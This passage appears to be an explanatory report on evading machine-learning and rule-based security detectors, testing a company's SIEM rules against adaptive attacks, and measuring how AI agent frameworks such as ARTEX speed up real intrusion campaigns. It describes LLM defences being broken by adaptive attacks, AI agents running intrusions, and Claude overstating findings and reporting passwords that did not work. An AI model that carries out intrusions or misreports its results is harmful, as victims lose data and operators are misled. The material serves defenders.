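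Random choice did well here too, at 59.4%. Most of the attack's success therefore came from its large stock of harmless-looking changes, and learning which to use added about 19 percentage points. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each change would affect the features that the detectors used, so their figures don't account for files broken by the changes, which Anderson and colleagues found when they ran theirs.

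Although there were half as many detections on the scanning service, a victim whose own product still detects the program is protected. Anderson and colleagues also point out that the scanners on such services are not the vendors' full products, which can watch a program while it runs.

The traffic attack needs far more queries, and the researchers behind it acknowledge that too many could trigger alarms. To have at least an even chance of sending 1,000 queries unnoticed, an attacker would need the risk of detection to be below about 1 in 1,400 per query. Computing time also limits attackers. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) allowed an attack on Windows detectors up to 240 search steps per file and describes much larger budgets as impractical for a real attacker, even though this attack received a score rather than only a yes or no.

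### Whether real attackers do this

Many attacks in this research use gradients. A gradient shows which small changes to a file would lower the detector's score fastest, and calculating one normally requires access to the detector's inner workings or to a good imitation of the detector. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) object that intruders have simpler options. Their objection carries weight partly because some of them, including Anderson, had themselves developed attacks on malware detectors.

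The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found decades-old tricks.

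They also argue that a learned model is only one part of a real defence, so an experiment on one isolated model leaves out the rest. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the early ones are meant to stop attacks that rely on many queries. The system combines the layers' results and doesn't react immediately, so a spammer gets no clear feedback on each attempt.

Their third argument is that counting only queries leaves out the attacker's labour. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a set of detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the winners may have spent more time thinking. Of the 88 papers on attacking machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in dollars.

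Other researchers have raised similar doubts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that network intrusion detectors aren't designed for outsiders to query, and regards simple changes made blindly as the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion attacks are impractical, especially against detectors that keep changing. Published success rates exceed 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found attacks less effective than that against live cloud services that classify images. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases and found that some were academic demonstrations that no criminal had an obvious reason to repeat.

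*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to Apruzzese and colleagues that an attacker doesn't need gradients and could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. The 59.4% success rate for random choice against Android detectors supports this. Another reply is that *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study of people who work with machine learning, found evidence of semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems.

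The evidence for the objection also has gaps. Victims rarely learn how an intruder prepared a file, so an incident database would contain few such cases even if they were common. The phishing company supplied pages that its detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled the detector completely would have been left out. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot yet prove their claim. In the laboratory that Sophos found in May 2026, AI agents automated the loop of trying, observing and changing, though nothing in Sophos's account suggests that they computed gradients.

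The objection is therefore probably right about gradients, but that doesn't make fixed detectors any safer. If old tricks and guesses are enough, attackers don't need anything more sophisticated. Defenders should worry more about how many unnoticed tries an intruder gets than about the mathematics the intruder might know.

An attacker can make a practically unlimited number of tries against the pump maker's antivirus program, but every try against the drawing limit carries some risk of being noticed. If the company has a 5% chance of noticing each query, it would catch a ten-query search only 40% of the time. To catch it 90% of the time, the company would have to notice about 21% of the queries. It could get closer to that rate by having someone review each account's alerts together, including those that looked harmless at first.

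## Testing a rule set against an attacker who changes

A company can look for ways around its own detection rules before an intruder does. It first maps its rules to the techniques in ATT&CK, checks that it is receiving the logs the rules need, and replays known attacks to see which rules fire. Then an authorised test team varies the attacks without changing what they achieve. The company scores both rounds, repairs the rules that failed and runs the test again.

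Most companies run their rules in a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from the whole network. Suppose the pump maker's SIEM has 200 rules. This figure and the company's test results below are invented.

### Mapping rules to techniques

The test team uses the mapping to decide which attacks to prepare. The mapping also produces a coverage chart, which marks every ATT&CK technique that has at least one rule. Many people read the share of marked techniques as a measure of protection. A firm that assesses cyber risk told Virkud, Inam and colleagues that its customers took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure" (*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*).

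Virkud and colleagues examined the rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, as of October 2022. ATT&CK then had 191 techniques for company networks, and each product had a rule for between 48% and 55% of them. But vendors also rate their rules by risk, and analysts with too many alerts are likely to leave those from low-rated rules until last. When the researchers counted only rules rated as high risk, coverage fell to 25% for Splunk and 26% for Elastic. Carbon Black did not publish comparable risk scores.

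A chart also doesn't show how many rules cover each technique. In each product, about 10% of techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for a single technique.

Vendors don't agree on the labels either. The researchers found 37 threats, such as particular malware or groups, that at least two of the products named in their rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. Elastic and Splunk had almost the same rule for suspicious use of one Windows program, but Elastic labelled it as a sign of command and control and Splunk as a sign of data theft. Two companies with nearly identical protection could therefore have different charts.

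Trying to cover every technique in the ATT&CK chart would be a mistake. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques, and the researchers read MITRE's descriptions to find out why. They judged that 21 had no effective detection method, often because any rule would raise too many false alarms. Another 13 target systems that software on laptops and servers can't observe, and eight take place on other organisations' websites. Crowley (2026) warns in *Using MITRE ATT&CK® as an Operational Framework*, a sponsored SANS Institute paper, that attempting equal coverage produces "shallow controls and false confidence". Even full coverage would leave gaps, because ATT&CK does not document every adversary behaviour, according to CISA's *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK® Mapping*.

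The pump maker's own mapping may be wrong. Many companies take rules from Sigma, a public collection in an open format that they can convert for their own SIEM. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reports that nobody checks Sigma's ATT&CK labels against what the rules match. One rule detects failed attempts to open the database of Windows services, but its label is for looking through a user's open windows. Of 3,110 rules, 348 had no technique label. A wrong label usually shows up in the replay, when an attack sets off a rule listed under a different technique.

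### Confirming that the logs arrive

A rule can't match an event that nobody recorded. BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025) reported on a study of more than 13,000 rules in hundreds of working SIEMs. On average, 13% of the rules could never fire because of problems such as misconfigured log sources and missing fields. At that rate, 26 of the pump maker's 200 rules would never fire. The companies collected enough logs to detect over 90% of ATT&CK's techniques but had working rules for only 21%. According to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, the companies covered four of the ten techniques that attackers used most.

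CardinalOps, which did the study, sells software for managing detection rules, so it benefits from alarming figures. The study also uses technique coverage as a measure, which has the faults Virkud and colleagues describe. The 13% figure is more useful, because any company can check its own rules for the same problem.

CISA (2025) and the US Coast Guard also reported insufficient logging, among other weaknesses, after searching a critical infrastructure organisation's network for intruders. In a separate exercise at a federal agency, CISA concluded that the agency did not collect, keep or analyse its logs effectively.

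Some of these faults are hard to see. The SANS Institute describes companies that record every program that starts but not its command line, the text that starts a program and sets its options. Thousands of events arrive each hour, so the log appears to be working. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) found that 45% of the search terms in one large group of Sigma rules applied to the command line, and those terms can never match if that field isn't recorded.

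A rule that has never fired, even by mistake, may not be receiving the data it needs, though it may just be precise. To check, the pump maker can perform a harmless action that the rule should detect on each type of machine, then look for the event in the SIEM and confirm that every field the rule reads is filled in. The test should include firewalls and storage devices, where intruders hid BRICKSTORM.

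### Replaying known attacks

In the replay, the test team carries out the attacks each rule is meant to detect, with written permission and preferably on machines set aside for testing. It records whether each attack worked and which rules fired. When Uetz and colleagues did this with 292 Sigma rules, they found 12 that failed to detect what they were meant to. All 12 would have counted towards a coverage chart if they had ATT&CK labels.

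*Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) reports results from more than 338 million attacks that the security firm Picus simulated on customers' networks between January and June 2026. The average score was 58% for logging but only 14% for raising an alert. Picus attributed 49% of rule failures to performance problems, up from 24% a year earlier, and 41% to log collection, down from 50%. Collecting more logs would therefore not fix many of the failed rules.

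Picus sells attack simulation, so low scores help its business, and its customers may not be typical. The 14% should also be read alongside Picus's finding that customers' defences prevented 69% of the attacks, since a company may not need an alert about an attack that failed. But once the simulated attacker had a valid login, the defences prevented only 37% of its actions, and only about 10% of attempts to explore the network and collect data. An intruder living off the land mostly does that kind of work, so an alert is often the only protection.

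A replay can make a rule look worse than it is. If antivirus software stops the attack at its first step, a rule that detects the third step has nothing to match. The team will see from its record that the attack never finished, and it can test the third step separately. A replay can also make a rule look better than it is if the rule recognises the testing software instead of the attack. The team can check for that by carrying out the attack by hand.

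Government agencies recommend a similar cycle in advisory text that the security vendor Validato has reposted. A defender chooses a technique, matches security products to it, tests them, analyses the results, repeats the process for the other products and tunes the defences. None of these steps changes the attack, so a company could follow them all and learn only how its defences would perform against an intruder who copies earlier attacks.

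### Varying the attacks

Uetz and colleagues measured how changing an attack affects whether Sigma rules detect it. They took all 292 rules about programs starting on Windows that were in the Sigma collection on 4 February 2021, which made up 41% of the collection. For each rule, they tried to carry out the malicious action on a test machine and confirm that the rule fired. They then looked for a different command that did the same thing without setting off that rule or any additional Sigma rule.

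The researchers could completely evade 110 of the rules and partly evade another 19, getting past at least one of the several alternative conditions in each. Together, these make up 44% of the rules. They suspected that 51 more were evadable but could not confirm it, usually because they didn't have the software involved or because a proper analysis would have taken too long. If all 51 were evadable, the share would be 62%.

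| Result | Rules | Share of 292 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully evadable | 110 | 38% |
| Partly evadable | 19 | 7% |
| Possibly evadable, not confirmed | 51 | 17% |
| Broken | 12 | 4% |
| No evasion found | 100 | 34% |

All the evasions were simple changes to the wording of a command. Uetz and colleagues produced at least three for each evadable rule, 512 in total, and shared the set only with researchers who asked for it. An intruder could also evade some of these rules accidentally by typing a command slightly differently than the rule's author expected.

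The figures describe one type of rule in 2021, and volunteers have revised the collection since. The researchers could also read the rules. An intruder can do the same with any public collection, but not with a company's private rules. Uetz and colleagues created the evasions in a test environment for security reasons, not in a live enterprise network as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran say. The Uetz study therefore doesn't show whether a company's staff or its other products would have noticed the attacks.

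For the pump maker's test, the team should know only what a real intruder could know. It can read the rules that came from Sigma, but it has to find the drawing limit for itself. It should also count its attempts, because a variant that took 50 attempts on the live network is less of a threat than one that worked first time.

The team may break the attack while changing it, as Anderson and colleagues did with some of their malware files. The rule then raises no alert because there is no working attack to detect, but it looks as if the rule has failed. The team can catch this mistake by checking that the attack achieved its purpose, for instance that the test file left the network.

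A team that is too gentle makes the rules look stronger than they are. If nearly every rule survives, the rules may be excellent, or the team may have tried only one kind of change. A second team, or a list of the kinds of change the first team tried, would help the company tell which.

### Scoring both rounds

Suppose 120 of the pump maker's 200 rules fire on the known attacks, and 66 of those still fire on the variants.

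| Round | Rules that fire | Share of all 200 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 120 | 60% |
| Variants | 66 | 33% |

The company should report 33% as its result, because an adaptive attacker can choose the variant. The 60% describes its protection against an attacker who copies known attacks exactly. Of the 120 rules that worked in the first round, 54 (45%) failed in the second. That is about what one would expect for public rules, since Uetz and colleagues fully or partly evaded 46% of the rules that weren't broken.

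The 60% still belongs in the report as a supporting figure because it helps the company decide what to repair. The 80 rules that missed the known attacks may need logs or corrections, while the 54 that missed only the variants need better conditions. If the company restores the logs for 26 of the 80 rules and all 26 then fire on the known attacks, the first score rises from 60% to 73%. If 55% of those 26 also fire on the variants, the same share as among the other rules, the second score rises only from 33% to 40%.

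A rule should count as surviving only if it fires on every working variant of an attack, since an intruder needs only one variant that evades it. Even then, 33% is probably too high an estimate of the share of rules that survive, because a more skilled team might evade more of them. The SANS Institute scores detections on a scale from −1 to 5, where 3 means a detection works against known patterns but probably misses variants. It suggests that most organisations score around 3 for the techniques they cover best.

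An intruder usually has to take several steps, so neither percentage is the chance of catching the intruder. If an intrusion involved five steps and each had an independent 33% chance of raising an alert, at least one alert would appear 86% of the time. With a 60% chance per step, that rises to 99%. Both results are optimistic, because an intruder who knows how to avoid one Sigma rule probably knows how to avoid others, and somebody still has to read the alert.

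Defences for language models show the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

A rule that scores low on variants can still be worth keeping. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined network alerts and incident reports from two of the largest customers of a security operations centre, a team that monitors networks for many organisations. Rules based on simple indicators contributed most to detecting incidents, although they are easy to evade. The study could count only incidents that somebody had detected, so its results favour rules that catch careless or repetitive attackers. But the pump maker has to deal with those attackers too, so it should keep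 the 54 rules while it looks for something better.

### Repairing the rules and repeating the test

When a variant evades a rule, the easiest repair is to add that variant to the rule. The team will then get an excellent score if it reruns the same variants, but only because they are now known attacks. The rules may do as badly as before against new variants. The team should therefore calculate the second score from new variants and keep the old ones to check that later edits haven't broken anything. The score also needs a date, because a detector's performance can decline as attacks and the network change.

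If someone repairs a rule by broadening its condition, it will raise more false alarms, and somebody will be tempted to narrow it again. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 6,859 rules from Sigma and Splunk's own collection. People had changed the detection logic of about 56% of them. Between a quarter and a third of rules went back and forth between revisions to catch more attacks and revisions to reduce false alarms, without settling on a stable version.

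Analysts usually narrow a rule by adding an exclusion, a condition under which the rule does not raise an alert. For example, the pump maker might exclude its backup program from the drawing rule, because that program opens every drawing each night. Among nine years of changes to Sigma rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. They estimate that 87% of exclusions remain in force after three years. An exclusion on the only rule for a technique was no more likely to be removed than one on a rule with many alternatives.

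A plausible reason they suggest is that analysts usually review a rule because it has fired, and an exclusion stops it from firing. Their counts are approximate because a program identified the exclusions, and a person who checked a sample agreed with about 83% of its decisions. Companies also make private changes that don't appear in a public collection.

Some exclusions are much more dangerous than others. An intruder without administrator rights could satisfy about 64% of those that refer to a file's name or location. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend starting a review with the 12% that such an intruder could satisfy and that also cover a wide range of files. The 18% that name a specific file in a protected place can stay. The pump maker would recognise a bad exclusion when a rule that passed last year's test fails this year's, although nobody remembers weakening it.

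Software might take over some of the repairs. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) describes a system that starts with an existing rule, works out which other techniques an attacker could substitute on the company's network, and uses a language model to draft rules for them. This should avoid rules for systems the company doesn't own. But Uetz and colleagues warn that automatically generated variants of rules can raise too many false alarms unless they are tuned to the company's normal activity. Any new rules would have to go through the same two rounds of testing as the old ones.

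### A detector that learns from the rules

Uetz and colleagues think it is practically impossible to rewrite the evadable rules to catch every variation, so they built AMIDES, a free program that runs alongside the rules and looks for events that resemble what a rule describes but don't match it.

AMIDES trains a classifier to distinguish the search terms in the company's rules, which represent malicious activity, from ordinary events on the company's network. It first breaks each command line into words, discards long numbers and identifiers, and gives more weight to rare words. When a new event looks more like the rules than like ordinary activity, AMIDES raises an alert and lists up to ten rules that the intruder may have evaded, so that an analyst knows what kind of attack to look for. The company doesn't need to collect examples of real attacks, and the original rules keep working as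 before.

The researchers evaluated AMIDES using four weeks of events from an organisation with more than 50,000 users. They trained it on the first two weeks and tested it on the other two, together with their 512 evasions. It detected 358 of the evasions, or 70%, and raised no false alarms on more than 74 million ordinary events. The right rule was in the list of ten for 95% of the detected evasions and at the top for 63%.

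A more sensitive setting detected 75% of the evasions, but only about one alert in ten was genuine. It raised roughly 250 false alarms a day to catch 26 more evasions over the whole test. A real network would probably contain far fewer evasions, so an even smaller share of alerts would be genuine.

AMIDES raised no false alarms at its normal setting, but it may raise some at other companies. The events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs such as document viewers, and they contained only 266 different program names. The pump maker's designers and programmers probably behave less predictably. Detection got worse when the researchers mixed some of the evasions into the events AMIDES learned as ordinary, which could happen if an intruder was already in the network during training. AMIDES also can't detect an attack that leaves no event resembling a rule,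 such as one hidden inside a legitimate program that is already running.

The researchers designed the 512 evasions to get past the Sigma rules, so they were adaptive attacks on the rules but not on AMIDES. AMIDES's 70% is therefore a first-round score, like the pump maker's 60%. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder could try to make a malicious command look more like ordinary activity. They expect this to be difficult because an intruder gets only one chance to avoid detection, but they leave it for others to test.

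AMIDES is free, so an intruder could practise on a private copy, but that copy would not have been trained on the pump maker's events. If the company installs AMIDES, it should tell the test team before the next round, let the team practise on such a copy, and then count how many of the resulting variants get past the company's own installation.

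## Measuring how AI changes the speed and scale of intrusions

The pump maker's test team can find out which rules an adaptive attacker would get past, but not how many attackers will try or how long the company has to react once a rule fires. AI is changing both, because some intruders now hand parts of their work to software agents that run continuously and can attack many organisations at once. A defender can follow the change by tracking breakout time, the number of targets per campaign, the human effort per target and the time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation.

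### What to measure

CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 had an average breakout time, the time taken to move from the first compromised machine to a second, of 29 minutes. The fastest took 27 seconds. The firm describes the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year (29 × 1.65). If the time itself had fallen by 65%, the 2024 average would have been 83 minutes. The figure covers only criminals, so the pump maker can't use it to estimate how fast a spy would move. Mandiant's 22-second figure is a separate measure of how long one gang typically takes to hand its access to another.

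The time from disclosure to exploitation is the interval between the public announcement of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it. A CrowdStrike report of August 2026 gives the latest figure, a gap of under 48 hours in 88% of cases between January and June. Two summaries of the report differ on when the gap begins. SiliconANGLE counts from the publication of a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw, while ASIS International counts from the disclosure of the flaw.

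React2Shell, a flaw in common web software, became public on 3 December 2025, and working exploit code appeared the next day. Two groups linked to China were attacking within 24 hours of the announcement, so their time to attack would be close to a day if measured from the announcement and close to zero if measured from the release of the exploit code. CrowdStrike's analysts had more than 800 leads to follow at more than 80 victims within four days. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day*, the analysts attributed the groups' speed to watching for disclosures and preparing tools in advance, which a group could do without AI.

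According to ASIS International, the 88% covers only observed exploitation of flaws with a public proof of concept. Because the sample leaves out every flaw that nobody attacked, the figure is not the share of all flaws that attackers exploit within two days. Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult because the 2026 edition of the report includes automated attacks, while previous editions counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard, according to SiliconANGLE.

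Targets per campaign is the number of organisations a group attacks in one operation. The number means little without a definition of "target", which could refer to an organisation whose website the group scanned, whose passwords it tried or whose email it read.

Human effort per target is the attackers' working time divided by the number of targets. It is the best measure of what AI might change, because a group that spends less labour on each target has time to attack organisations it would once have ignored. Outsiders can almost never measure it directly, so they rely on substitutes, such as how often a person instructed the AI agents.

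| Measure | Latest figure | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 29 minutes on average | Criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike saw in 2025 |
| Disclosure to exploitation | Under 48 hours in 88% of cases | Exploited flaws with a public proof of concept, seen by CrowdStrike in January to June 2026 |
| Targets per campaign | More than 200 in 11 days | One Chinese group, Vapor Panda, in October 2026 |
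| Human effort per target | Perhaps four to six human decisions per campaign, with no figure in hours | One Chinese campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 |

Reports on AI-run intrusions often measure the time from when an attacker first targets an organisation to when the attacker gains privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers. This period starts earlier than breakout time and usually ends later, so the two can't be compared directly.

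### How an agentic framework works

An agentic offensive framework connects a language model to ordinary hacking tools. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) describes it as attack software with a planner. A person sets a goal, and the software breaks it into steps, runs the tools and uses the results to choose what to do next, often against many targets at once.

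Attackers can divide the work among several AI agents. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Vapor Panda campaign in which a main agent gave tasks to planner and worker agents, which stored what they had learned in a shared graph. When one route failed, the agents tried another. Human intruders also act, observe and adjust, but with agents, nobody has to read each result before the next attempt.

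Most of the time AI saves probably comes from shortening the pauses between steps. Suppose an intrusion takes 60 steps, each tool runs for one minute, and a person needs nine minutes to read each result and decide what to do next (all invented figures). The intrusion takes ten hours. If a model does this reading and deciding in ten seconds, the intrusion takes 70 minutes. The saving is smaller where the delay has another cause, such as waiting for an employee to open an email.

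The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) explains that ARTEX, the most widely reported framework, has no model of its own and connects to other companies' models, including American and Chinese ones. In the copies attackers controlled, Chinese models were the most common, particularly low-cost ones from DeepSeek. A model provider can therefore interrupt a campaign by closing the attacker's account, but the attacker can connect the same framework to a different model.

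People still choose the targets, set the goals and supervise the agents. They may also supply information the agents could not have found. In an intrusion at a Greek government body, Vapor Panda's operator gave the agents data taken from the organisation's mail server in 2022, and the agents used it to read mailboxes. A group with years of stolen material can probably get more from the same framework than a newcomer can.

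### The first public cases

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first detailed account of an intrusion campaign carried out mostly by AI. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

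Claude also made mistakes. It overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. A figure such as "90%" for the model's share of the work doesn't show how much human time that checking took. To use invented figures again, if a campaign would have taken people 100 hours and the model did 90% of it, ten hours of human work would remain, but 20 hours of checking would bring the total to 30.

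Anthropic operates Claude, so it could see the attackers' instructions and the model's replies, which no victim could have seen. The security firm Cyderes predicted in its analysis of the case that AI would shorten some intrusions to minutes or hours.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which an attacker seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud infrastructure. The attacker then used a coding chatbot and a set of agents with prepared instructions to plan, build and run a large campaign to steal login details. CyberInsider reports that building and launching the campaign took less than six hours, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* counts the original break-in as part of that time.

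In either version, the six hours include preparation, which victims ordinarily don't see, so the people whose login details the attacker stole would have seen only the last part. The case is therefore good evidence that one person or small team can now prepare a campaign within a working day, but it doesn't show how quickly an intruder moves through a network.

### ARTEX: released in July, withdrawn in October

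Claude Code is a commercial product, and Anthropic could close the attackers' accounts. ARTEX was harder to control because anyone could download it. A developer using the name "Autumn-27" released it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a tool for penetration testing, in which a company permits somebody to attack its systems. Within ten weeks, between 1,500 and 2,000 GitHub users had marked it as a favourite.

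The FBI says malicious use of ARTEX began by August at the latest. Attackers used it against South Korean financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described that campaign on 7 October.

The developer withdrew ARTEX the next day. In a statement quoted in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), the developer wrote that the tool was for learning, research and authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and promised to release no more public versions.

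Other people already had copies of ARTEX when it was withdrawn. The FBI lists modified versions, translations, archives and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News reports that 8,427 ARTEX consoles, the web pages from which users control the software, were visible on the public internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal, or about 160 a day over 47 days.

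The withdrawal evidently didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but it's unclear from the numbers whether it slowed the spread, because news coverage of the South Korean attacks was introducing many people to the tool in the same weeks. Researchers and authorised testers also run some of the consoles, and some of them presumably installed the software because of the news. The FBI gives a much lower figure of just over 1,600 exposed consoles in early November. The higher figure counts every console seen over almost six months, which may explain much of the difference. Both counts miss consoles on private networks, where a careful attacker would put one.

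### Storm-0940 and the 2,250 customers

On 21 October, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) linked ARTEX to Storm-0940, a group Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group had attacked ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service protects data that customers keep with Microsoft and Google, so customers had already given it access. With stolen credentials for the service, Storm-0940 could try to enter customers' systems by posing as their backup provider.

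According to Greig's article, the group had also broken into organisations in government, defence, finance, energy and other fields since September. In several cases, it gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Microsoft added that most of the targeting had failed.

The most striking figures are for attempted sign-ins. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft as saying the group could "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". A tenant is one organisation's separate area in a cloud service. At that rate, one attempt on every tenant would take about 47 seconds.

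Microsoft also counted more than 111,000 failed sign-ins on 11 October. At 2,900 a minute, those would have taken only 38 minutes, so either the high rate lasted for a small part of the day or the figures refer to different activity. Most of the attempts were wasted, because nearly 98% of the activity consisted of lockouts, in which an account temporarily refuses every attempt after too many failures. An ordinary script can also try thousands of passwords a minute, so the sign-in rate is weak evidence of what the AI contributed. The three-hour intrusions are better evidence, because a person or program had to decide what to do with each new piece of access.

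Accounts also differ on what the count of tenants measures. The FBI's November warning stated that the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprinted the warning six days later, has "attempted sign-ins" in the same sentence, and The Hacker News also describes attempts. The FBI had presumably corrected its text, but anyone who read only the earlier version would think the group had broken into more than 2,250 organisations. None of these accounts gives the number of tenants the group entered.

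### Vapor Panda's 200 targets

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a Chinese espionage group that used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and another commercial model. CrowdStrike first identified Vapor Panda in 2021 but had not seen it use AI tools before. The campaign began on 17 October, and over 11 days the attackers used a single ARTEX controller against organisations in at least 14 countries.

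The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. CrowdStrike confirmed follow-on activity at nine of them, where the group installed a backdoor, then explored the network and tried passwords. At 12 or more others, CrowdStrike saw the group testing passwords or looking for login details.

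The confirmed share is

9 ÷ 200 = 4.5%

and the true value is slightly lower, because the group had more than 200 targets. If the nine and the 12 are added together, CrowdStrike has described some specific activity at about one target in ten. On average, the group took on at least 18 organisations a day and achieved one confirmed intrusion every 29 hours.

These figures are strong evidence that Vapor Panda's targeting was broad. CrowdStrike concluded that tools like ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets than it could by hand, and that the group was expanding its usual work. Both conclusions seem right, but CrowdStrike did not publish how many organisations the group used to attack in an 11-day period, so outsiders cannot calculate how much it expanded.

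The figures are much weaker evidence of how often the attacks succeeded. "Targeted" could mean a brief scan or a determined attempt, and each meaning would give a different success rate. CrowdStrike also published its findings within about two days of the end of the 11-day period, so an intrusion that succeeded in November would not be among the nine. Other intrusions may have succeeded without leaving evidence that CrowdStrike could find. For example, CrowdStrike lists one Latin American foreign ministry as a likely victim, in addition to two it is sure about. If it missed as many intrusions as it confirmed, the success rate would be 9%.

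Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had publicly confirmed the findings. But the evidence was unusually direct, because the controller had intermittently exposed the attackers' tools, target lists and records of what the agents did. The group may have other controllers that expose nothing.

A campaign with a low success rate can also claim more victims if it attacks many more organisations, so defenders shouldn't take comfort from a rate below 5%. Suppose a team working by hand can attack 20 organisations in 11 days and break into six of them (30%). With a framework, it attacks 200 in the same period and breaks into nine. Its success rate has fallen to 4.5%, but it has 50% more victims. If 2,000 organisations would interest this team, the average organisation's chance of becoming a victim in that period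 has risen from 0.3% to 0.45%. The numbers for the manual campaign and the pool of 2,000 are invented.

Human effort per target is still unknown, and CrowdStrike did not report the size of Vapor Panda's team. If three people each worked eight hours a day for the 11 days, they spent 264 hours, or about 1.3 hours for each of 200 targets and 29 hours for each confirmed intrusion. With ten people, both figures would be more than three times as high. The recovered records show an operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points, so the campaign required some human effort.

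CrowdStrike was able to measure more precisely how much of the work AI did. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Agents usually reread much of the same record at each step, so the total probably counts a lot of text more than once. At a hypothetical price of ten cents per million tokens, reading them would have cost $140. If the real price was close to that, a state-backed group could afford to run the model against a few hundred more organisations.

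### A fast agent in a slow intrusion

On 2 November, the security firm Kaspersky described attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source framework. Kaspersky did not name a group but thought the operators spoke Chinese.

According to Zorz, they broke in by hand through a database server, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Only after that did they install the program that carried out the AI's commands. Zorz's account gives enough detail to time the same intrusion in several ways:

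| What is timed | Duration |
|---|---|
| The agent securing its access and examining the first machine | Two minutes |
| Mapping the rest of the network | About five hours |
| Moving to other machines, stealing passwords and exporting a database | Under an hour |
| From installing the agent to controlling administrator accounts | Three to four days |
| From the original break-in to controlling administrator accounts | About 18 or 19 days |

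The attackers spread and stole a database in less than an hour, but if they had not moved to a second machine before that, the breakout time was more than two weeks. Reporting only the first figure would be accurate but would make the intrusion seem more alarming. The attackers spent most of the elapsed time waiting, for reasons Kaspersky could not see. They may have been busy with other victims or setting up the framework. The defenders had those two weeks to find them, and a defender who assumed that every AI-assisted intrusion ends within hours might have stopped looking for signs of one that started earlier.

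The human attackers also seem to have kept ordinary working hours. Their control server mostly restarted during the business day, although the agents could have run at any time.

Three days before Kaspersky's report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) described a much faster case. Sabin (2026) reported in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber war* that a group linked to China had gained deep access to a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told her that he had tried ARTEX and found that it probed websites much faster than a person could. The tool still needed a weakness to exploit.

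### The FBI's warnings

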